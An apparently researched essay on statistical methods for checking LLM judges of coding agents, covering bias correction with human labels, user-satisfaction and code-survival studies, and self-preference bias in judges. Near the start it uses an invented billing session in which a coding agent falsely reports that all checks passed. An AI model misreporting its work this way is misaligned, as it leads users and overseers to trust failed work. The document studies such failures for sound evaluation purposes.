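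Some facts about a coding session can be checked without relying on raters' opinions. The log of the invented billing session shows that the static check failed, so a rater who accepts the agent's claim that all checks passed is wrong, however many others accept it. Planted faults provide more such cases. If the judge finds more of these faults than individual people do, without raising more false alarms, that would support Explyt's argument much better than any agreement figure.

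When the judge and a rater disagree about whether something happened, the organisers could show both claims to another expert, without revealing who made them, and ask which one the log supports. They could also test whether tiredness causes raters' mistakes by giving each rater the sessions in a random order. If it does, accuracy should fall towards the end of a long sitting and recover after a break. If accuracy stays the same, the cause is probably something else, such as vague instructions.

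Checking disagreements can't reveal mistakes that people and the judge share, which Omar and colleagues list as a limit of their test. A judge and a tired rater may both accept an agent's confident final message, and because their verdicts match, the other expert would never review the session. Only planting faults, or carefully reading some sessions on which everyone agreed, would expose these shared mistakes.

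Facts may not settle disagreements about severity. A developer who checks every result may find the billing agent's false report a minor nuisance, while one who relies on the agent's word may consider it disqualifying. Before recruiting raters for scores like these, Explyt would have to decide whose standards the judge should follow.

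## Correcting a judge's scores with a small human sample

Once a team has decided whose standards its judge should follow, those people only need to label a small sample of the runs the judge has scored. The team then uses the judge's errors on that sample to correct an agent's average score or pass rate over all the other runs. The judge's individual verdicts stay as unreliable as before.

A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree well with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on uncorrected judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly. The p-values in Explyt's comparison reports have the same weakness, because they account for chance but treat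 the judge's scores as correct.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

The older of the two main methods comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges that pass or fail each run. The method needs two rates, estimated from a sample of runs that people have labelled good or bad. *Sensitivity* is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad runs that it fails.

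If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate *p* combines the good runs it rightly passes and the bad runs it wrongly passes:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. As a check, in 100 runs the judge would pass 36 of the 40 good ones and 24 of the 60 bad ones, or 60 in total.

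The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies errors in the estimates. In the example, *J* is 0.5, so a 1-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a 2-point error in the result.

The method can also produce impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the error rates. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

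### Adding the average difference

The newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's mean over all runs and adds the mean difference between human and judge scores on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's mean on all runs + mean of (human score − judge's score) on labelled runs

Suppose the judge's mean score is 0.62 overall. On the labelled sample, people give 0.50 on average and the judge gives 0.60, so the judge scores 0.10 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52. This method works for any numeric score, including AgentLens's 0, 0.5 and 1, whereas the simple Rogan-Gladen formula needs pass or fail verdicts.

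The confidence interval has to cover two sources of chance variation, the runs that the judge happened to score and the runs that people happened to label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance as the sum of the two:

variance = (variance of judge's scores) / (runs scored) + (variance of the differences) / (runs labelled)

Their formula assumes that the two sets of runs don't overlap, which matters little when people label only a small share of the runs. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate. Scoring more runs with the judge shrinks only the first term, while the second shrinks with more human labels or a judge whose errors vary less.

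For example, suppose the judge gave pass or fail verdicts on 1,000 runs and people labelled 100 of them. Among those 100, the judge passed 15 runs that people failed and failed 5 that people passed. The first term is 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 = 0.0002 and the second is 0.19 / 100 = 0.0019, so the margin is about 0.09. The table compares this with other uses of the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
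|---|---|---|
| Judge's 1,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 0.62 | ±0.03 |
| The 100 human labels alone | 0.50 | ±0.10 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.53 | ±0.13 |
| Basic PPI | 0.52 | ±0.09 |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 0.51 | ±0.08 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin, but that margin leaves out the judge's bias. Rogan-Gladen does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that basic PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

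Basic PPI can lose to human labels too, if the judge makes enough mistakes. The tuned version, PPI++, avoids this in large samples by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean human score + λ × (judge's mean on all runs − judge's mean on labelled runs)

A weight of 1 gives basic PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.6. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.375, just below that threshold, so the modest gain in the table is about what we should expect.

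### When the correction no longer fits

Both methods assume that the judge makes similar errors on the labelled runs and on the runs whose scores are being corrected. Drawing the labelled runs at random from the full set ensures this, apart from chance differences between the two groups. A stratified sample needs reweighting first.

Labels from an older or different set of runs are riskier. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 65% of runs when the true pass rate is 50%, so PPI subtracts 15 points. If the team then applies the same correction to a better agent with a true rate of 80%, the judge passes 80% of runs because its two kinds of error cancel out, and PPI wrongly lowers the result to 65%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it needs only the two error rates to stay the same.

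But the error rates may differ between agents. Suppose that the judge is more lenient with agents built on models from its own family, as some judges are, and its specificity for them is only 0.5. An agent with a true rate of 40% then passes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of the time. Correcting this with the specificity of 0.6 measured on other agents gives (0.66 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 52%. The agent scores 12 points higher than an equally good rival from another family, and the correction makes the scores look more trustworthy. Detecting the problem requires human labels for each agent, or at least each family.

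*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows on real data that a shared correction can make a judge's comparison of two models less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Uncorrected scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared set of labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

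Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, which is the right direction but too large. The differences in error rates need not come from favouritism, since a second judge, itself a Gemma model, also put Gemma 3 behind.

Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between models, both with confidence intervals. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, a shared correction can mislead when the models perform similarly. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically equal.

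Correcting the judge's scores on the AgentLens leaderboard would take a lot of human labeling for little benefit. Each agent has only 32 sessions, so 15 labels per agent would cover almost half of them, and even a good judge would then narrow the interval only slightly. Having people score all 32 would be simpler. A correction makes more sense for an agent that produces thousands of runs, such as a product in daily use.

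### PULSE: predicting what users would have said

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tried this on the coding agent OpenHands in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* Their method, PULSE, applies PPI++ to ratings from ordinary users. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the web interface prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, but users rated only 1,747 sessions (about 5%).

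A statistical model predicted the missing ratings from 15 features of each session, such as the user's mood, the number of messages and whether the agent pushed code to the shared repository. A language model labelled nine of them. The predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with real ratings. Language models that read the whole session and guessed the rating had lower correlations, of 0.14 to 0.23, and tended to predict lower ratings than users gave.

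The team randomly assigned conversations to different versions of the agent and compared satisfaction. The table gives the change in percent, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
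| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| A different memory limit | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The intervals narrowed by 40% on average, with a range of 6% to 69% across the separate tests. The larger reductions are hard to explain because, under the standard PPI++ formula, predictions with a correlation of 0.29 can narrow an interval by only about 4%, and a 69% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.95. The model may have learned from the same rated sessions later used to correct it, which would make its errors look too small. The results that became significant only after adding predictions therefore need confirmation on new ratings.

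Users also chose whether to leave a rating, so the labelled sessions weren't a random sample. Rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages but differed little on the other features. If users who give up in frustration rarely rate the agent, no formula can recover their opinions from other users' ratings.

The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is more secure because it was significant from the ratings alone. It also contradicts the benchmarks. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues matched each of seven kinds of task with a public benchmark. GPT-5 won on six benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of task. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark, but its user ratings were 17.9% lower.

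The correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences was −0.18 for this pair of models and 0.66 for the two Claude models. These results show that a model can score higher on a benchmark without users rating it higher. They don't show how closely benchmarks follow satisfaction in general, because each correlation is based on only seven points and is compatible with zero.

### The OpenHands critic: learning from what happened to the code

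In March 2026 an overlapping team used what later happened to the code, which is more concrete than the impression a star rating records. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, which they call a critic, to score an agent's work from the record of the session. They divided conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished.

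The study uses two outcomes: whether maintainers merged the pull request that the segment contributed to, and *code survival*, the share of the segment's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged version. Survival can separate useful work from discarded work within one pull request. But only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label.

To learn from the rest, the team had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for up to 24 features, including insufficient testing, repeated failed actions and requests to undo the work. They did not show o3 the outcomes. They then trained the critic to predict the 24 labels, as well as the outcome where one existed. Unlike PPI, which corrects the scorer's average afterwards, this method uses the outcomes to train the scorer.

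On segments held back from training, the best critic reached an AUC of 0.69 for code survival. AUC is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Without the 24 labels it reached 0.65, and a critic trained only on benchmark sessions reached 0.45. For merging, though, the labels lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

The team also used the critic to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, its choice passed 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random choice. Over the whole benchmark, the pass rate rose from 73.2% to 77.8%. When the critic chose among four attempts by a single model, the gain on tasks with mixed results was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the larger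 gain may therefore come from the critic recognising the stronger model's style.

A second use of the critic was to stop at the first attempt it approved. This took 1.35 attempts on average, instead of eight, and raised the pass rate on the mixed tasks by 17.7 points. But the critic trained only on benchmarks also raised the pass rate on the same test, by 12.9 points, even though it did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts. The test may therefore overstate how well critics choose.

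The third was to select sessions for training another coding model. That model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before the training and 47.8% after training on the critic's selection. The gain is only six tasks, well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. Selecting sessions by real outcomes was more useful, as the model solved 50.4% after training on sessions whose code had fully survived.

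One problem for model-written reviews is that two of the faults they label predicted failure on SWE-bench but not in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts that o3 labelled as insufficiently tested were 21 points less likely to pass, and those with repeated failed actions were 20 points less likely. In real use, insufficient testing made a difference of only 1 point, and segments with repeated failures were 6 points *more* likely to succeed. A user's request to undo the work was a much better warning, since segments with one were 13 points less likely to succeed.

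Nobody checked o3's labels against human ones, so some of the faults may be false alarms. Real outcomes are also noisy, and a long struggle may just mean that the user persists until the code works. Still, a judge that heavily penalises the repeated edits in the billing session may be measuring something that has little effect on whether the code is kept.

### Satisfaction, merging and expert rating

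These results raise doubt about which human judgement a correction should target. Users' ratings, maintainers' decisions and experts' scores are all human judgements, but they are only loosely related. In the PULSE data, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.12 with whether the agent pushed code and 0.10 with whether it committed any.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the attempts they had decided on. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, while the type of fix and the evidence for it made no detectable difference. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections.

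Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes they could run, 6 worked as described. We can't compare the two success rates directly because the team chose the two groups differently, but merged fixes clearly don't always work as described.

Expert ratings are closer to what a written review is meant to do, since an expert can look for specified faults. They are also noisy, as METR found, and what they measure depends on the instructions the experts receive. METR told its maintainers to ignore whether a pull request included proper tests, which they would normally require. They might have accepted fewer patches under their usual rule.

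The three standards would give different results for the invented billing session. The user sees the invoices in the right order, reads that all checks passed and may well give five stars. A maintainer might merge the fix, and every line the agent wrote could stay in the code. An expert who reads the log would find the false report and mark the session down. If Explyt used star ratings to correct its judge's Pleasantness score, it could reward the agent for a false report that the user never noticed.

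## Self-preference: telling bias from deserved preference

A judge's errors can depend on which agent produced the work. They are most likely to favor agents that run the judge's own model or a close relative of it, but when a strong model prefers its own work, that work may be better.

How often a judge prefers its own answers is poor evidence of bias, because those answers may be better than its rivals'. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, yet it still ranked its answers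 slightly higher than the other judges did.

### What counts as self-preference bias

*Self-preference* means that a judge favours its own output, whether or not the output deserves it. *Self-preference bias* is the undeserved part of that preference. *Family preference* is an undeserved preference for output from other models in the judge's family. AgentLens could show family preference, because its GPT-5.4 judge has reviewed sessions by GPT-5.5.

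A lenient judge scores everyone highly, including itself, and this alone is not self-preference bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, it is

judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias

The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from other models in its family. Suppose leniency is 0, sensitivity is 0.8 and self-bias is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to an answer from an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own.

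The team applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human raters for each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-bias, two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. However, the raters' average alpha was only 0.28, and a regression on such noisy scores controls for only part of the real differences in quality. Some of a strong model's deserved lead may therefore appear as self-bias.

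Low scores can also hide a judge's preference for its own answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale than the other judges did. Yet it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, presumably because it marked its rivals' answers down even more.

Position bias can look like self-preference if the judge's own answer usually appears in the position the judge favours. Showing each pair in both orders guards against this, but has a drawback discussed below.

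A judge can also favour its own text without recognising it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance at naming which of ten models wrote a text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed models two responses and asked which one was theirs, and in a separate test asked which one was better. The models that most often identified their own text also tended to rate it as better most often, and models did worse at recognition when the other response came from a stronger model. They seem to pick good text as their own, so a strong model can appear to recognise its work because the work is good. Most models still beat chance against models of equal strength, so quality doesn't fully explain the results.

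### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

To measure bias, a researcher needs a reference verdict, such as a test result or a human judgement, that shows which output is really better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, then split the bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Here, accuracy is the share of comparisons that the judge's own output deserves to win. Unearned credit is how often the judge picks its own output when that output deserves to lose, and unrecognised merit is how often it picks the rival's output when its own deserves to win.

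Suppose a judge deserves to win 70% of its comparisons. It votes for itself in 90% of those, and in 40% of the comparisons it deserves to lose:

bias = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05

The judge votes for its own answer 75% of the time and deserves the vote 70% of the time, so its net bias is only 5 points. That figure doesn't show that the judge votes for itself in 40% of the cases where its answer is worse. If it voted for itself in only 80% of the cases where its answer is better, the net bias would be −2 points. The judge would then seem to undervalue its own work, even though it still backed 40% of its inferior answers.

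The net figure is useful for checking whether a judge has inflated an average score. Anyone who relies on single verdicts, for example to choose between two patches, also needs the figure for unearned credit.

For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of three other models as the reference. This vote agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B as judge gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama as judge gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The reference gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's net bias was about −2 points even though it rated its own answers higher than Llama did. Its unearned credit could still be high.

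### Tests with known answers

Much of the later work builds on *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and short Python tasks. An answer key or a test suite determined which answers were right. To separate deserved from undeserved preference, the study used only pairs with exactly one right answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

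Models that solved more tasks were also better judges, and the correlation was strongest for code, at 0.90. Stronger models also preferred their own answers more often, and were mostly right to. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own code, that code was the correct one in 85% of cases on average. The share was 98% against the tiny Llama-3.2-1B but 40% against GPT-4o, so a judge can look fair simply because its rivals are weak.

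When a judge's own code was wrong and the rival's was right, the judge still preferred its own in 40% to 68% of cases, depending on the judge. On mathematics and factual questions, this rate tended to be higher for more capable judges. It reached 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, but that figure averages the results against seven rivals with equal weight. Weak rivals rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so the results against them rest on very few cases. Against GPT-4o alone, Qwen's rate was 53%.

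Chen, Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that larger models are less biased. Net bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for the 14B version. Both findings can be true, because a strong model seldom deserves to lose, so even high unearned credit adds little to its net bias. But the smaller model's 41.7 points may reflect random choice rather than favouritism. A judge that chose at random would give itself half the votes, and if it deserved only 8% of them, its net bias would be 42 points.

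### Favouritism or guessing?

Roytburg and colleagues object that earlier measurements of self-preference may partly measure how bad the judge is at judging. When a judge can't answer a question, its own answer is usually wrong, and it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. It may then credit its own wrong answer because it can't see the error, even if it has no bias toward its own work.

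They correct for this with a matched control. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and find a third model whose answer was also worse than that reference answer. The judge compares each of the two worse answers with the reference answer, and the difference between its two votes is the excess credit it gives itself. If a judge prefers its own inferior answers 40% of the time and other models' inferior answers 35% of the time, only 5 points are self-preference bias. The other 35 points come from poor judging that helps any weak answer.

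Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, including those by both Chen teams. The other two covered news summaries and multiple-choice reading questions. The table averages the published results for each task, and each result covers one judge on one dataset.

| Task | Results | Unearned credit | Excess over the control | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 11 | 33% | 4 points | 7 of 11 |
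| Mathematics | 11 | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
| Factual questions | 11 | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |
| Following instructions | 8 | 38% | 7 points | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | 5 points | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35% | 11 points | 3 of 3 |
| Reading questions | 3 | 33% | −3 points | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48% | −21 points | 0 of 4 |

Most of the apparent bias disappears, but 28 of the 54 results remain significant, when chance alone would produce about three. Other papers cite the study as showing that guessing explains about 90% of self-preference. The underlying figure, 89.6%, means different things in the abstract and the introduction, so it is safer to rely on the 54 separate results.

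The control also reverses the trend with size. The smallest models had looked the most biased because they were guessing, but some of the capable models did favour themselves. On following instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, and its excess was −0.2 points. The excess grew for larger Qwen models, to 4.9 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had the largest excess, at 10.3 points.

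The control's main weakness is that two answers that lose to the same rival need not be equally bad. For GPT-4's news summaries, the control models were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which would help explain why the excess fell so far below zero. In general the matching seems reasonable, because judges with higher win rates tended to have control models with higher win rates (a correlation of 0.85), and the results were similar when the team used only control answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own answer.

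### Comparing judges on the same answer

Another approach is to have different judges rank the same answer, so that differences in their verdicts can't come from the answer's quality. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 1.26 places when the judges received no scoring criteria, so the rubric didn't cause it.

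GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5's was only 0.97, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the other judges ranked its answers second on average, so its gap could be at most about one place. This measure therefore can't show that Opus is less biased than Sol. It also uses the other judges as the standard, and they may be wrong. The team's review by physicians is still incomplete, so we don't know whether Sol overrates its answers or the other models underrate them.

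In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge assessed its own output, so the study measures only family preference.

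Each comparison splits one point of support between two candidates. A candidate gets the whole point if it wins in both orders, and each gets half if the verdict reverses. An average candidate therefore gets 0.5 per comparison.

A judge's self-preference is better measured as its support for its own model family minus the other judges' average support for that family. The more obvious measure instead subtracts the judge's own average support for other families.

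| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Difference within one judge | Other judges' support for this family | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

By the first measure, Qwen is strongly biased and Yi is not biased at all. By the second, their family preference is identical. To see why, write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

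*P*(*j*,*c*) = 0.5 + *q*(*c*) + *e*(*j*,*c*)

Here *q*(*c*) is how far family *c*'s support from the whole panel is above or below average, and *e*(*j*,*c*) is the extra support it gets from judge *j*. There is no term for leniency because every judge gives out the same total. The values of *q* sum to zero across families, and the values of *e* sum to zero for each judge and for each family.

Now take a family *f* and its own judge. Within that judge's verdicts, the other three families' values of *q* must add up to −*q*(*f*), and their values of *e* to −*e*(*f*,*f*). Their average support is therefore 0.5 − (*q*(*f*) + *e*(*f*,*f*))/3, and

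difference within one judge = 4/3 × (*q*(*f*) + *e*(*f*,*f*))

This includes *q*(*f*), the family's quality. If we keep the family fixed instead, all four judges' support contains the same *q*(*f*), and it cancels:

difference between judges = 4/3 × *e*(*f*,*f*)

Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, so the first measure overstated Qwen's self-preference and hid Yi's. Across the four families, that measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality. The corrected self-preference was positive and statistically significant for all four, ranging from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma and averaging 0.067.

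This comparison is also relative to the panel, so Awuni and colleagues added a human check. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266 (a kappa of 0.482). The team could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. In a statistical analysis of those verdicts, a candidate's odds of support were about 45% higher when it came from the judge's own model family, and about 47% higher once the analysis included the human verdict. Human opinions of quality therefore don't explain the preference, though the labels are too noisy to rule out smaller differences in quality.

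### Familiar text and authorship labels

A judge may favour responses from its own model family because it can predict their text more easily. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the beginning of every response. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the response came from its own family. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Similar training, for example, could make a response both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be favoured by it.

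Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using text the models had written. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored their own and each other's selections on a seven-point scale. The models' selections differed in recognisable ways. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the team controlled for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection similar scores, the average preference was 0.003 points.

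The estimate was 0.18 points with those two judges included, so excluding them matters. But a second analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no reliable preference. Together with the evidence on predictability, this suggests that judges respond more to familiar wording than to familiar choices. However, choosing story elements is very different from answering a medical question, so the difference in tasks may explain the contrast.

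Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections with the first label scored about 0.4 points higher, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the real model names instead, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. So labels can shift scores in either direction, and hiding them doesn't remove a preference that comes from the text.

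### When the order decides the verdict

In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two responses swapped places. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Random mistakes alone can't produce reversal rates above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability *p*, independently each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5. The order must therefore have affected Gemma's and Yi's verdicts to some extent. If the content had no effect on Gemma's verdicts, it would have to choose the same position about 88% of the time to reverse this often.

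Counting reversed verdicts as ties keeps position bias from being counted as family preference, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. The average preference was 0.211 on the pairs with consistent verdicts, compared with 0.067 when reversals were counted as ties. The consistent pairs were easier to decide and more of them came from Qwen, so 0.211 isn't a better estimate. Still, the gap means that a small measured preference is weak evidence that an unstable judge is fair.

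### What a second judge would add

All of these models are open-weight and now old, and none of the material was code, so the 0.067 can't be used to adjust the AgentLens leaderboard. The design is still relevant because, with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, a high score for GPT-5.5 could reflect good work, the judge's preference for its own model family, or both.

Adding a second judge can reveal a disagreement about the agents, but it can't show which judge is biased. Suppose a GPT judge gives a GPT agent 80 points and a Claude agent 75, while a Claude judge reads the same sessions and gives the agents 70 and 71, respectively. The GPT judge is more lenient overall, but leniency doesn't affect the GPT agent's lead over the Claude agent, which is +5 with the GPT judge and −1 with the Claude judge. The 6-point difference could come from the GPT judge favouring the GPT agent, the Claude judge favouring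 the Claude agent, or some of each. Explyt's own test with two judges has the same limit. To find out which judge is biased, Explyt would need a judge from a third family or human scores for some of the sessions.

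## Self-preference in evaluations of code, and what reduces it

Explyt tested how much its judges favour their own model families by using two models with similar scores, because a small preference can most easily change the winner when scores are close. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same runs of both agents, one dimension at a time. This gave 157 comparisons, close to the 160 that 32 pairs of sessions and five dimensions would produce.

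### Explyt's test with two judges

The judges picked different winners in 36 comparisons (23%). Podivilov and colleagues sorted these by direction:

| Dimension | Each judge favoured its own family | Each judge favoured the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 11 | 0 |
| EndResult | 7 | 3 |
| ToolCalls | 7 | 2 |
| InstructionCompliance | 3 | 2 |
| Pitfalls | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

If the judges disagreed only at random, the two columns should be about equal. If random disagreement produced about 7 cases in each direction, an excess of 22 remains, or 14% of all comparisons. Half of that excess comes from Pleasantness, the dimension that depends most on taste.

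The 36 disagreements aren't independent, because one pair of sessions can supply up to five of them and each task appears twice, once with each simulated user. If they were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about three times in 10,000. The Pleasantness result partly avoids this problem because its 11 disagreements must come from 11 different pairs of sessions, covering at least six tasks. By chance, six tasks would all point the same way about 3% of the time. Pleasantness is also the most lopsided of five dimensions, so even this result is only suggestive.

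A test like this can't show which judge is biased, and no person rated the sessions. A preference that both judges share would not appear in these counts.

Podivilov and colleagues point out that both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average. This is a good argument, because family preference should make a Claude judge less likely to prefer a GPT agent. However, the pairwise prompt gives the judge a written review of each agent as its main evidence, and Explyt doesn't say which model wrote the reviews for this test. If GPT-5.4 wrote them, as it did for the leaderboard, any preference for GPT-5.5 in those reviews could have influenced both judges.

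The average shift between the judges was about 4% of the full range of scores, or 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is much smaller than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, which was at least 0.37 on every dimension. But it is about as large as the Pleasantness gap of 0.0875 between two DeepSeek models in Explyt's report, so when models are that close, changing the judge can move scores as much as changing the model.

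### What this means for the leaderboard

On the AgentLens leaderboard, GPT-5.5 has a quality index of 73.0 in Explyt's harness and Sonnet 4.6 has 70.2. Sonnet passed more of the formal checks (81.2% against 75.0%), so GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead comes entirely from the judge, GPT-5.4, whose five scores add up to 363 for GPT-5.5 and 340 for Sonnet.

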